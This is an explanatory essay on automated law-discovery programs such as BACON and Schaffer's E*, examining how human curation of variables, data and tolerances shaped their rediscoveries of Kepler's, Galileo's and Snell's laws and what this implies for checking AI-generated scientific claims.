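# What automated law-discovery systems reveal about overseeing AI-generated science

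## What is a law-discovery program, and why does it matter for oversight?

A law-discovery program takes in observations and returns a formula or general rule that describes them. Artificial intelligence researchers have written such programs since the 1970s. *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery* (Langley and Zytkow, 1988) defines the task as finding one or more general laws that summarize a set of observations. Most law-discovery programs are designed only to summarize observations, not to explain them. For example, the ideal gas law summarizes measurements of a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, while the kinetic theory explains why the measurements come out that way by treating the gas as a crowd of colliding particles.

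Law-discovery programs matter to people who oversee AI, who must check what a system produces and decide whether to rely on it. AI systems now produce many scientific claims, and it is often hard to tell how much of a claim came from the system and how much from the people around it. This is usually easier to tell with the older law-discovery programs, because many are small enough that a reader can list the inputs, follow the steps by hand and compare the output with a textbook.

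### Finding a quantity that stays constant

Langley and Zytkow explained the method with six idealized measurements of a falling body. The program receives the first two rows of this table and computes the other two.

| Time (T) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (D) | 0.098 | 0.390 | 0.880 | 1.572 | 2.450 | 3.534 |
| D/T | 0.98 | 1.95 | 2.93 | 3.93 | 4.90 | 5.89 |
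| D/T² | 9.80 | 9.75 | 9.78 | 9.83 | 9.80 | 9.82 |

The example program, BACON, has three rules for relating two quantities. If both rise together, it computes their ratio. If one rises while the other falls, it computes their product. If a quantity has nearly the same value in every measurement, it proposes that the quantity always has that value. Here distance (D) rises with time (T), so the program divides D by T. D/T also rises with time, from 0.98 to 5.89, so the program applies the ratio rule again and divides by T once more. D/T² stays between 9.75 and 9.83 in every measurement, so the program proposes that it is constant, which is a form of Galileo's law of falling bodies.

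The three rules don't refer to gravity or motion. By applying them repeatedly, the program can build increasingly complex expressions. Once it has computed a ratio, it treats the ratio exactly as it treats a measured quantity, so it can go on to form products of ratios, ratios of those products, and so on.

### The search space

A program's search space is the set of all formulas or ideas it can consider. According to Darden (1997), in *Recent Work in Computational Scientific Discovery*, viewing discovery as a search through candidates, guided by rules of thumb, opened the subject to AI methods. A program cannot find a formula outside its search space, so one that can only multiply and divide will never return a formula containing a logarithm, however good the data.

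Widening the space makes it harder to search, because the number of formulas grows very fast with their length. With one variable, one constant and the four operations of arithmetic, there are 16 ways to write a formula with one operation, 5,120 with three, and about 36 trillion with ten, if x + c and c + x count separately. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering physical laws with parallel combinatorial tree search*, built a program that evaluates hundreds of millions of candidates within seconds, but even that is a tiny fraction of the formulas with ten operations. So somebody has to decide what to leave out. Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences*, explain that too narrow a space may exclude the right equation, while too wide a space makes the search unmanageable or lets in complicated formulas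 that fit the noise.

Many current law-discovery programs do symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits data. Ordinary regression adjusts only the constants in a form that a person has chosen. For the table above, the best straight line is D = 6.87T − 0.92, which puts the body 0.23 units above its starting point after a tenth of a second. A straight line is the wrong form for this law, and ordinary regression cannot change the form. In symbolic regression, the user supplies a library of symbols (plus, times, sine and so on) and the program tries combinations of them. A common method imitates evolution by keeping the formulas that fit best, altering and recombining them, and repeating the process. Because a long enough formula can pass through every point, errors included, these programs also weigh simplicity. Their output is often a list of formulas that runs from short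 and rough to long and accurate.

### Discovery, rediscovery and curation

Galileo's law was more than three centuries old when BACON found it. When a program finds a law that its builders already knew, the result is a rediscovery, and most of the early programs' successes were rediscoveries. Rediscovery and discovery can be hard to tell apart. *Kosmos* (2025) presents an AI scientist, a system of AI agents that carries out several stages of research, from idea to written report. Three of its findings match results in unpublished or preprinted manuscripts that the system did not open during its runs. Four others are new to the literature.

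Builders who know the answer may steer a program towards it without meaning to. Darden, who had tried to program episodes from the history of genetics, described the difficulty of finding a design between one that trivially reproduces what its author is looking for and one that cannot do the task at all. The designs differ because of choices that people make before, during and after the run.

People can shape a result at six points: the question, the variables, the data, the search space, the settings, and the choice of what to report. Together, these choices make up the curation of the result. The falling-body example contains all six. Someone decided to ask how the distance of a fall depends on its duration, and picked distance and time as the variables, leaving out the object's weight, shape and colour. The data are six clean readings at even intervals, with no air resistance. The search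 space includes ratios, and the program can reach the answer in two divisions. The settings include how much a ratio can vary and still count as constant. The program accepts D/T² at a tolerance of one percent but rejects it at a tenth of a percent, because the readings scatter slightly. Finally, Langley and Zytkow chose to report an example that works.

Choices that look minor can decide the outcome of a test. Ruan and colleagues tested several programs on formulas such as (x + 1)³/(x² − x + 1), using values of x between −1 and 1. The formulas look much like polynomials over that range, and the older programs almost always failed to recover them. A range from −10 to 10 made the problem easier. The choice of what to report also matters. Ruan and colleagues counted a run as a success if the true equation appeared anywhere on the program's final list. That is reasonable when the tester knows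 the true equation, but a scientist who doesn't know it still has to pick one formula from the list.

This curation is legitimate. Every scientist picks a question, decides what to measure and throws out bad readings. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) points out that researchers make decisions about data and parameter settings throughout a study, that these decisions can affect the results, and that most scientists do not use the tools that could record them. Bartlett and colleagues go further and recommend one kind of curation, using knowledge of the subject to guide the choice of mathematical building blocks.

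A law can be true even if people prepared the variables for the program that found it. In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach separated the context of discovery, or how scientists arrive at an idea, from the context of justification, or the grounds for accepting it. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) applies this distinction to AI and concludes that a result is scientific if its justification is rigorous, whatever its origin. But when nobody discloses the preparation and the program gets the credit, this misleads readers, who then expect the program to do as well on the next problem, where nobody may have prepared the variables.

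### Verification, reproduction and replication

Verification means establishing that a claim is true, by any method. Reproduction means getting the same result again from the same data, code or system. Replication means getting a consistent result from new data or a new experiment. The distinction between reproduction and replication follows the National Academies; other writers sometimes reverse the two terms.

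The falling-body table shows how much reproducing, replicating and verifying a result can differ. Reproducing the result means running BACON's rules over the same six measurements, which gives 9.8 every time. Replicating it means dropping some heavy objects from rest, timing them, and checking whether D/T² is constant again. It will be, but in metres and seconds the constant will be about 4.9. Verifying the law can mean deriving it from Newton's mechanics, in which a body falling from rest with constant acceleration g covers a distance of ½gT². D/T² should therefore equal half of g, and g is about 9.8. Langley and Zytkow gave no units for their idealized numbers, and they probably used g where half of g belonged. The slip doesn't harm their point, since the form of the law is right, but reproducing the result any number of times would not have revealed it.

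Real science has had more serious cases of this. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) describes how the astronomer Walter Sydney Adams announced in 1924 that he had confirmed the gravitational redshift, a prediction of general relativity. The prediction was correct, but Adams's measurements and theoretical assumptions were both flawed, and it took decades for later experiments to correct the errors.

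### Why rediscovery is useful to an overseer

New findings are expensive to check. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) observe in *FIRE-Bench* that testing an AI system's novel claim may require laboratory experiments or large studies with human experts. When the task is to rediscover a known result, the overseer already has the right answer and can score the program against it.

Wang and colleagues built such a test from published findings in machine learning. An AI agent receives a research question, such as how a language model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information sits in a long text. It does not receive the original experimental design or the conclusion (in this case, that accuracy is highest when the information is near the start or the end). The agent plans and runs experiments and writes up its findings, and an automated judge then compares its claims one by one with the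 published ones. The strongest agent they tried, from the 2025 generation of models, scored below 50 out of 100 on a measure that combines how many of its claims were right with how many of the published claims it found.

Known answers can also be used to score the judges, which may be the more valuable use. Wang and colleagues compared their automated judge with human verdicts on a third of the cases, and it scored 0.89 out of 1 on the same combined measure. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checked three automated judges against panels of five experts and found that the judges agreed with the panel about as well as the experts agreed with one another. Its test, which gives language models 118 problems from current research, also separates proposing laws from choosing among them. Weaker models proposed laws as good as those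 of the leading models but chose worse ones to submit.

The weakness of rediscovery as a test is that a language model may have seen the law in its training text, and a formula it remembers may look just like one it has inferred. Huang and colleagues tested for this by giving fourteen models the variable names but no data. Every model could still write down the published formula on 11 of the 118 problems, and none could on 46. To address this problem, the researchers add something new to a published formula, simulate data from the altered version, and see whether a model finds the addition. The best model, GPT-6, averaged 72 on a scale where 50 means recovering only the published form and 100 means recovering the complete altered law.

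Another remedy is to train a model only on old text and ask it for laws discovered later. Keeping later information out is hard, because dates in historical archives are sometimes wrong and digitization adds more errors. The journalist Zhang Jiaxin (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an Einstein-style scientific breakthrough?"), describes a model that was supposed to know nothing after 1930 but could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

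### Three questions about AI-generated science

In November 2026, the Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge and the company's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, the proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code that has passed several independent checks, but there is no version a person could read. AI's results in the empirical sciences are more mixed. On *EurekaBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can find the mechanisms behind observations, the strongest agents come close to human scientists in predictive accuracy but score far lower on scientific insight. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) argues that the bottleneck in AI-assisted science is now verifying results rather than generating them.

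The history of law-discovery programs is therefore useful for reading and testing particular claims, not for arguing that AI can't discover things. It bears on three questions: how much of a result people and earlier work supplied, which claims people can check, and what they should do with a claim that nobody can reproduce.

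## What was BACON given before it found Kepler's law?

BACON's most famous result is its rediscovery of Kepler's third law. In 1618 Johannes Kepler found that the cube of a planet's distance from the Sun, divided by the square of the time it takes to orbit, is the same for every planet. Langley wrote the first BACON at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1970s. Over the following decade he, Zytkow, Gary Bradshaw and the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon developed it through six numbered versions. They named it after Francis Bacon, the philosopher who urged scientists to work upwards from observations to laws. Their publications describe most of what went into the program, so a reader can work out how much of Kepler's law it had to find itself.

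### Three invented planets

BACON.1, the first version, was given data on three planets that its builders had made up. Miller and Banerjee (2025), in *The BACON system for equation discovery from scientific data*, rebuilt the program in a modern programming language and reprinted the planets' data, in which D is distance and P is the period, the time for one orbit.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
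|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |

The program starts with only the D and P columns. P rises as D rises, so the program computes their ratio, D/P, which falls from 1 to 0.333. Because D rises while D/P falls, the program multiplies the two to get D²/P, which rises from 1 to 3. D/P falls as D²/P rises, so the program multiplies these as well. The result, D³/P², equals 1 for all three planets. The program stops there and proposes that D³/P² is always constant.

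BACON discards any term it has already seen. Otherwise it could multiply D/P by P, get D back and repeat the same steps. Miller and Banerjee count a term as constant if every value lies within a set percentage of the average, called the tolerance. The values 0.80, 0.95 and 1.25 average 1, so they pass at 30 percent and fail at 15. The data for the invented planets pass at any tolerance, but real data don't. Langley counted a run as a success if any combination of settings reached the law.

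The search is short. The ratio and product rules can produce only a power of D multiplied by a power of P. Miller and Banerjee also cap the number of steps. At the lowest cap that reaches Kepler's law, they count ten possible relations.

### Two columns of numbers

BACON received only the two variables in Kepler's law, though a person could record many other things about a planet, such as its brightness, its colour or the tilt of its orbit. In *The Search for Regularity*, Langley, Zytkow and colleagues (1984) acknowledge that the programmer provides the relevant variables, and list the choice of variables among the questions that BACON leaves unanswered.

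Kepler had no such help. Heeffer's *Models of Scientific Discovery* compares BACON's runs with the historical record and describes some of Kepler's earlier attempts. In 1595 Kepler tried to explain the planets' distances by nesting the five regular solids inside one another. In 1599 he tried musical intervals, which put Jupiter at 4.745 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, while his figure from observations was 5.246. By his own account, he reached the third law after working on Tycho Brahe's astronomical observations for seventeen years. He thought of it on 8 March 1618, rejected it because of a calculation error, and returned to it on 15 May.

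BACON's builders prepared the numbers as well as the variables. In their 1987 book *Scientific Discovery*, which Heeffer quotes, they say the figures for the three planets "were contrived to fit Kepler's law exactly".

Later versions worked on planets with real names. Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981), in *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, gave BACON.4 distances and periods for the six planets from Mercury to Saturn and described them as data that Kepler might have gathered. With the Earth's distance as 1 and periods in days, BACON.4 found that D³/P² was 7.50 millionths for all six. Somebody apparently used Kepler's law to calculate the distances from the periods, because the values agree more closely than real measurements would. For every planet except the Earth, the value is within one part in 100,000 of 7.5. Real measurements would put Jupiter off by about a tenth of one percent,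 because Jupiter is heavy enough to affect its own orbit slightly.

The shortcut probably made little difference. Heeffer reprints the distances Kepler used in 1618. With the same periods, they give values of D³/P² between 7.42 and 7.55 millionths, all within one percent of their average. At a tolerance of one percent, BACON would still have treated D³/P² as constant.

Heeffer also objects to the run with BACON.3, which received a "slope" for each planet in place of its period. The slope is the angle that a planet covers in a day, or 360 degrees divided by its period (4.09 for Mercury, 0.986 for the Earth). He argues that the slope already contained the law, but it is only the period in another form, and the program still had to find how the slope varied with distance.

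### A second formula for the same planets

Heeffer has a stronger objection. The three invented planets also fit this formula exactly:

P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 0.6

For planet B, with D = 4, the formula gives 2.93 + 5.67 − 0.6 = 8. It also gives 1 for planet A and 27 for planet C. BACON.1 could not have found this formula, because its rules form only ratios and products. A program that fitted quadratic curves would have found it and missed Kepler's law. Both formulas fit the data, so the choice between them came from the rules that people had written.

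One more planet would separate them. At D = 16, Kepler's law gives a period of 64 and the quadratic gives 69.

Heeffer calls the quadratic simpler than Kepler's law and goes too far in concluding that the builders set up BACON's rules to find Kepler's law. The quadratic has three adjustable constants, so some quadratic will fit any three planets at different distances, whatever their periods, and the fit is no evidence for it. Kepler's law, D³/P² = 1, has only one adjustable constant, so one planet is enough to set it and the other two can test the law. The same rules also find Galileo's law of falling bodies, so they are not specific to Kepler's.

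The suspicion is partly justified, though. Bradshaw, Langley and Simon (1983) report in *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation* that they debugged the first versions of BACON mainly on data for Kepler's law, Ohm's law of electric current and the law of refraction. Debugging a program on a problem means changing it until it solves that problem, so BACON's later success on Kepler's law is weak evidence of what it could do on a new problem.

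A spurious law is a formula that fits the data at hand but is not the relationship that produced them. Heeffer uses a famous example from astronomy, the Titius–Bode law, as a warning. It gives the planets' distances from the Sun, in multiples of the Earth's distance, as 0.4 + 0.3k, where k is 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The formula comes within about five percent for Mercury, Venus, the Earth and Mars. It also fitted two bodies discovered after it was first written down, Uranus and the dwarf planet Ceres, which filled the gap at k = 8. But it failed for Neptune, discovered later still, which it puts at 38.8 times the Earth's distance when the actual figure is about 30.

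### The law of refraction

Refraction is a worse case for BACON. Light bends when it passes from air into water. If i is the angle between the incoming ray and a line perpendicular to the surface, and r is the corresponding angle for the bent ray, then sin i divided by sin r is constant for a given pair of materials. Thomas Harriot, Willebrord Snell and René Descartes each found this law between 1600 and 1630.

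Simon and colleagues write that "The data given BACON.4 are the sines of the angles," rather than the angles themselves, so the program needed only one division to find the law relating them. BACON.5 received lengths instead, but they were the two sides of a right-angled triangle whose ratio is the sine, which Heeffer points out amounts to the same thing.

The sines were not measurements either. In Heeffer's copy of the table, three of the nine values for the second material are greater than 1, which is impossible for a sine. If he copied the table correctly (he did garble a column of the three-planet table), somebody must have produced those values by applying the law itself, multiplying the first column by a constant.

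Historical data would have led to a different law. For centuries the standard figures for refraction were the ones Ptolemy measured in the second century. The table below compares his angles for light passing from air into water with the values the sine law gives. The last row shows Ptolemy's angle divided by n, where n is the angle in air divided by 10°.

| Angle in air | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° | 50° | 60° | 70° | 80° |
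|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy's angle in water (r) | 8 | 15.5 | 22.5 | 29 | 35 | 40.5 | 45.5 | 50 |
| Sine law | 7.5 | 14.9 | 22.1 | 28.9 | 35.2 | 40.6 | 45.0 | 47.8 |
| r/n | 8 | 7.75 | 7.5 | 7.25 | 7 | 6.75 | 6.5 | 6.25 |

Heeffer fitted a curve to Ptolemy's figures and found, to his surprise, that all eight values follow r = (33n − n²)/4 exactly. At 40 degrees, for example, n is 4 and the formula gives (132 − 16)/4 = 29. The formula is still wrong, and its error grows at steep angles, reaching 2.2 degrees at 80.

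Heeffer thought that BACON.3 would miss this formula and that only an early BACON.5, which could fit polynomials, would find it. But a simpler route exists. BACON.4 looks for straight-line relations between pairs of terms and forms ratios or products when it finds none. If it divided r by n, it would get the last row of the table, which drops by exactly 0.25 at every step. That is a straight line, and it leads directly to the wrong law. (This assumes a tolerance strict enough to reject a straight line between r and n themselves.)

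The wrong law would even have looked plausible, because Ptolemy's tables for the other pairs of materials follow the same formula, with 33 replaced by 29 for air to glass and by 39 for water to glass. Each pair of materials would have had a single constant, as in the true law.

The regularity comes from the way people prepared the table. Each of Ptolemy's steps is half a degree smaller than the one before: 7.5, 7, 6.5 and so on. Heeffer traces this to ancient astronomers' habit of building tables from steadily shrinking steps, though another historian he cites suspects that a later Greek or Arab editor introduced it. Kepler noticed the pattern in 1604, in a table that the medieval scholar Witelo had copied almost unchanged from Ptolemy. He concluded that "Witelo laid his hand upon his refractions gathered from experience". BACON had no way to detect this kind of adjustment in its data.

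Supplying the sines would have hidden even this problem. In Ptolemy's figures, sin i divided by sin r ranges from 1.25 to 1.34, always within five percent of its average. A program given the sines and a five-percent tolerance could therefore get the right law from the doctored table, while a program given the angles and a strict tolerance could get the wrong one.

The hard part of finding the law of refraction was deciding to look at sines. Kepler drew a diagram of rays entering water and guessed that the ratio between some two lines in it would stay the same at every angle. He tried eleven ratios and rejected them all, although the correct one was in the diagram. Heeffer argues that guessing there was a constant ratio was the real discovery, and that Snell and Descartes, who both read Kepler, probably reasoned from it. The evidence for what they did is indirect, but BACON.4's run clearly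 begins after someone has decided to look at sines.

### What the later versions added

BACON's builders knew many of its limits and worked on them, in one case by extending it to laws with more than two variables. BACON.6, for instance, received three values each for the pressure, temperature and amount of a gas, which makes 27 combinations, and looked up the volume for each. It first varied the pressure alone and found how volume depends on it. Then it treated the constants from those results as new data and found how they depend on temperature, and finally how the new constants depend on the amount. This gave the ideal gas law, PV = 8.32N(T + 273), where V is the volume, N the amount and T the temperature in Celsius. (Langley and colleagues print a minus sign before the 273, but their volumes require a plus.) The law contains the conversion from Celsius to the Kelvin scale, which starts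 273 degrees below zero Celsius, although nobody had given the program that scale.

*Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* (Langley, 1979) reports that the third version could also identify and ignore irrelevant variables. This partly answers the complaint about variables, because the builders no longer had to supply exactly the right list. They still had to include every variable that mattered, and somebody had to be able to change one thing at a time, which is easy with a gas but impossible with planets.

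BACON.4 could introduce quantities that were not in its input. If a constant changed when one substance replaced another, the program stored its value as a property of the substance. It found mass, density, specific heat and the refractive index this way. It sometimes needed a hint. For example, it could find mass from colliding blocks only after its builders specified that the two blocks in a pair were interchangeable.

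The best case for the program is probably Black's law, which predicts the final temperature when two liquids mix. Around 1760 the chemist Joseph Black explained experiments then about thirty years old by giving each substance its own capacity for heat. Bradshaw and colleagues say they did not build BACON with this law in mind. BACON.4 produced only an incomplete version, but BACON.5 found the law and introduced specific heat in the process. It was helped by an assumption that the two liquids play symmetrical roles, though other versions reached the law more slowly without it. Bradshaw and colleagues also doubt that Black worked from the data alone. He already distinguished the quantity of heat in a body from its intensity, and they show that someone who starts with that distinction can almost deduce the law.

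BACON.4 could ignore small errors in the data but not large ones, and it could not take back a generalization that turned out to be too broad. BACON.6 was much less sensitive to noise because it fitted constants to forms of law that the user supplied, such as y = ax² + bx + c or sin(y) = ax + b. It started with values of 1, 0 and −1 for the constants, adjusted them in ever smaller steps and kept the versions that matched the data best. But a person now had to choose which forms to consider, so to find the law of refraction from angles, the user would have to suggest sines.

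This kind of help is easy to overlook when comparing programs. Miller and Banerjee tested their rebuilt BACON.6 against PySR, a modern symbolic regression program, on a puzzle. If people enter a room one at a time, and a year has n days, how many will enter on average before two share a birthday? Srinivasa Ramanujan had found a formula that approximates the answer. Miller and Banerjee gave BACON.6 the form of the answer and asked it only for the constants, while PySR had to find the form as well. From eight data points, BACON.6 recovered the formula's main constants closely, with a mean squared error about 7,000 times smaller than PySR's. The result shows how useful it is to have the right form, but it is weak evidence about which program is better at discovery.

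### What the builders claimed

Much of Heeffer's critique assumes that BACON was supposed to explain how Kepler and the others made their discoveries. Langley and colleagues say their aim was narrower. They wanted methods sufficient for making such discoveries and were not trying to explain historical details. The philosopher Downes, in *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery*, quotes a similar passage from the 1987 book, which limits the research mainly to "finding a set of mechanisms that is sufficient to account for discovery". On this view, the invented planets are enough, because they show that a few general rules can get from two columns of numbers to Kepler's law without any flash of genius.

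Whether a method is sufficient, however, depends on where it starts. Simon, one of the builders, says in *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (1987) that the programs began from essentially the same initial conditions as the human discoverers. This is roughly fair for Kepler's law, at least for the final step, since Kepler had the distances and periods. It is wrong for refraction, because Kepler had Witelo's angles, while BACON was given sines that somebody had already calculated.

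Heeffer also overreaches when he says data-driven search does not fit Kepler's discovery at all. Bradshaw and colleagues call the same discovery pure induction, because no theory of the time dictated the form of the law. Kepler left no account of how he found the law, as Heeffer admits, so neither side can prove its case from the historical record.

In 1981, Simon and colleagues conceded that BACON had found nothing new to science, and that until such a program did, critics could claim its programmers had implicitly given it the knowledge it needed. They knew of no formal procedure for judging that claim, so they said one could only examine the program for assumptions tailored to the answer. They judged BACON reasonably free of them. That judgment seems right about BACON's rules, but most of the tailoring was in the data, where examining the program alone would not reveal it.

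Simon later tested the search on people. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, Qin and Simon (1989) gave fourteen people the planets' distances and periods without telling them what the numbers represented, and recorded the participants as they searched for a formula. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close. Their rules of thumb resembled BACON's.

This is good evidence for Simon's view that the search uses ordinary problem-solving. It also shows that the search takes some skill, since nine of the fourteen did not come close. But the experiment started where BACON did, with two columns that somebody else had picked, so it doesn't show how a scientist comes to put those two columns side by side.

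Simon acknowledged this gap in 1987, writing that before anyone can fit a formula to data, they need data that a smooth formula could have produced. He compared this to a recipe for rabbit stew that begins with catching the rabbit. Such data are much rarer in biology and the social sciences than in physics. He said he had come across them only once in his career, in figures on how often words appear in books and how city sizes are distributed.

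Langley later worked on problems where well-chosen columns were not enough. In *Two Kinds of Knowledge in Scientific Discovery*, Bridewell and Langley (2010) describe law discovery as "knowledge-lean", meaning that the programs use little knowledge of their subject. They add that theory influences which variables scientists choose and which data they collect, even when the models are purely descriptive. Their own program, IPM, combined known processes, such as growth and predation in an ecosystem, to explain observations.

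One of IPM's tasks was to predict the water level in a Danish fjord from a year of hourly records. With a partial model and 16 types of process to choose from, there were more than 65,000 possible model structures. On tasks like this, IPM sometimes ranked scientifically implausible models above plausible ones because they fitted the data better. Bridewell and Langley then added explicit rules about which combinations of processes make scientific sense. The new version searched less and produced models that scientists found more plausible. Scientists often leave such knowledge unstated, but these rules were part of the program's input, so a reader can inspect them.

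## How did BACON do on data nobody had chosen for it?

On real data that nobody had picked to suit it, BACON found the scientist's formula about a third of the time and a different one almost as often. These results come from *Bivariate Scientific Function Finding in a Sampled, Real-Data Testbed* (1993), for which the computer scientist Cullen Schaffer rebuilt the core of the program and ran it on measurements from old issues of a physics journal.

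Earlier demonstrations could not show how often BACON would succeed on a new problem. In the literature on BACON and its successors, Schaffer counted only six or seven examples from real scientific practice. Many of the others used artificial data, such as BACON's data on three invented planets.

BACON's builders had demonstrated it on three sets of real data, with tolerances of 7.5, 15 and 30 percent. Each time, they set the tolerance just high enough for the program to reach the known law, which someone who didn't already know the law couldn't do. In Georg Ohm's data on electric current, for instance, the values that BACON had to treat as constant differ from their average by up to 14.1 percent, so the program misses the law at any lower tolerance. The builders were open about adjusting this setting. Heeffer quotes their remark that, to imitate scientists who first accept a loose law and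 later correct it, they would only have to "set the error allowance generously at the outset" and tighten it afterwards.

### A test fixed in advance

Schaffer tried to collect every example from the *Physical Review* of the first two decades of the twentieth century in which a scientist had proposed a formula relating two variables and the data appeared in a table. He excluded graphs because reading numbers off them adds errors, and he used old issues because modern ones rarely print tables. He added 57 cases from textbooks, dissertations, laboratory reports and other sources, for a total of 352 data sets in 217 cases. A case usually consists of one to four data sets that a publication used to support the same formula.

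Schaffer used the first 117 cases to develop his ideas. According to his *A Proven Domain-Independent Scientific Function-Finding Algorithm* (1990), the journal's data had "a devastating effect" on the programs he had written by then. He redesigned them, froze every program and setting, and only then collected another 100 cases, containing 192 data sets, from the journal.

This made it a prospective test, meaning a test on cases that the tester collects after finalizing the program and its settings. The tester therefore cannot tune the program to fit those cases, even by accident. Schaffer later realized that he should have run one version of BACON at two more tolerances, but he refused to add those runs because he had already seen the test cases.

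A program scored a match if its formula had the same form as the scientist's. If the scientist had proposed V = 2.2I, for example, V = kI counted as a match and V = kI² as a different answer. A program that matched two of the four data sets in a case earned half a case. Schaffer presumed that different answers were spurious. He accepted that a program might have found something the scientist had missed, but thought this much less likely because the scientist knew the subject. The scores therefore measure agreement with physicists of the time, who could have been wrong.

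### One wrong answer for every right one

The table shows the results for the 100 test cases. The last row is for E*, a program that Schaffer designed himself.

| Program | Tolerance | Scientist's formula | Different formula | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACON | 50% | 37.9 | 37.2 | 24.9 |
| BACON | 30% | 33.0 | 31.3 | 35.7 |
| BACON | 15% | 24.9 | 24.3 | 50.8 |
| BACON | 7.5% | 17.8 | 13.8 | 68.4 |
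| BACON | 3.75% | 12.8 | 10.3 | 76.8 |
| BACON | 1.875% | 4.6 | 4.4 | 91.0 |
| BACON | 0.9375% | 0.5 | 1.9 | 97.6 |
| E* | – | 31.5 | 10.2 | 58.3 |

These figures slightly flatter BACON. When several formulas passed the tolerance, Schaffer assumed that the program would report the scientist's.

At a tolerance of 30 percent, BACON matched the physicists in 33 cases without using any knowledge of physics. Schaffer considered this a real success, and it counts against the view that a program can never find a scientist's law from the data alone. But BACON gave a different answer in 31 cases, so a scientist who followed up all its proposals would spend nearly half the time on false leads.

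Tightening BACON's tolerance from 30 to 3.75 percent removed right and wrong answers at about the same rate. The right answers fell from 33 to 13 and the wrong ones from 31 to 10. At just under one percent, BACON matched the physicists in only half a case. The planets obey Kepler's law to within about a tenth of one percent, which is unusually clean by comparison.

Closeness of fit is a poor guide because a wrong formula can fit very closely. In one of the journal's data sets, a straight line comes within 0.04 percent of every point. But the remaining errors follow a smooth curve, which they would not do if the relationship were a straight line. The physicist had proposed a far more complex formula.

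BACON did worst when it proposed a straight-line relation involving terms it had constructed itself, as it did for Ohm's data. In the prospective test, at a tolerance of 30 percent, these answers were right in fewer than 3 cases and wrong in almost 9. At 15 percent, they were right in fewer than one case and wrong in more than 9.

### Evaluation was harder than search

Schaffer next removed parts of BACON to see which ones it needed. He first restricted it to straight lines and simple power laws, such as y = kx², between the two original variables. At a tolerance of 30 percent, the restricted version still found the scientist's formula in 30 cases and gave 22.5 wrong answers, down from 31.

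Schaffer then dropped the search altogether. His very simple program, E, calculated six fixed expressions: y/x², y/x, y²/x, xy², xy and x²y. It reported whichever was most nearly constant, as long as every value lay within 10 percent of the average. Schaffer had designed E after seeing 25 of the test cases, so he ran it only on the other 75. It gave 13.0 right answers and 9.4 wrong ones, while the restricted BACON, at the same tolerance, gave 10.4 right and 8.1 wrong.

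The difference is too small to show that E was better. The restricted BACON gave 0.60 wrong answers for every right one on all 100 cases but 0.78 on these 75, because they happened to be harder. Still, checking six formulas did about as well as BACON's search, even though E could not report a straight line unless it passed through zero.

One reason is that physicists mostly used a few kinds of formula. They proposed that y was proportional to x in 14 of the 100 cases, a straight line with a constant added in 21, some other power law in 16, and a power law with a constant added in 19. Only 30 needed anything else. BACON's builders had concentrated on searching an unlimited space of formulas and paid little attention to judging the results. Schaffer quotes them as saying they "hold no particular brief" for the tolerance rule, which turned out to account for most of the program's success.

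Finding formulas and choosing among them remain separate problems in modern work. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (Desmond, 2025) proposes searching every formula up to a given size, so that the search cannot miss a good one. The method still needs a separate rule for choosing among the results, and the one it uses measures accuracy and complexity in the same units of information.

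### How E* judged a fit

E* was Schaffer's attempt to judge formulas better. It considers a straight line and six power laws, and it can also report that it found no relationship. It judges the power laws mainly by distinction and significance.

Distinction means that the best formula fits clearly better than its rivals. E* fits all six power laws and measures how much of the variation in y each leaves unexplained. It then divides the runner-up's unexplained share by the best formula's to get a ratio, D. If the best leaves 0.19 percent unexplained and the runner-up 1.09 percent, both fit very well, but D is 5.7.

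A pattern is significant if it is unlikely to have arisen by chance in random data. E* applies this idea in reverse. It adds a constant to the best power law, changing y = kxⁿ to y = kxⁿ + c, and calculates a standard statistic, t, for the constant. If t is near zero, there is no reason to add the constant, which supports the original formula. If t is far from zero, the original formula may be missing something.

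E* accepts the power law if ln t < 0.6 ln D − 2. This means t must be below about 0.4 when D is 5.7, but can be as high as 2.1 when D is 100. A formula that easily beats its rivals can therefore pass with more evidence against it.

If the power law fails, E* tries a straight line with a constant added. The line must fit better than similar curves, both its constants must be significant, and its errors must not follow a curve. This last check is meant to catch cases like the misleading straight line above.

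Schaffer found these rules by trial and error, plotting D and t for the 117 preliminary cases and drawing the dividing line by eye. Good results on those cases would therefore have meant little, but E* also did well on the 100 new ones. It matched the physicists in 31.5 cases and gave a different answer in 10.2, or about three right answers for every wrong one.

E* achieved this partly by giving no answer in 58 cases. Giving no answer is often more useful than guessing, because when a program reports many false laws, the user has to work out which of its results to believe.

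The seven formulas could have matched the physicists in at most about 51 cases, so doing much better would still require a wider search. BACON already searched more widely but gained little from it, because it could not distinguish its trustworthy formulas from the rest.

Schaffer expected newer programs to do worse than BACON, which he said was hard to beat even though it was the oldest program of its kind. This was only a prediction, since BACON was the only earlier program he tested. He offered to test any other program whose author sent him the code and suggested settings.

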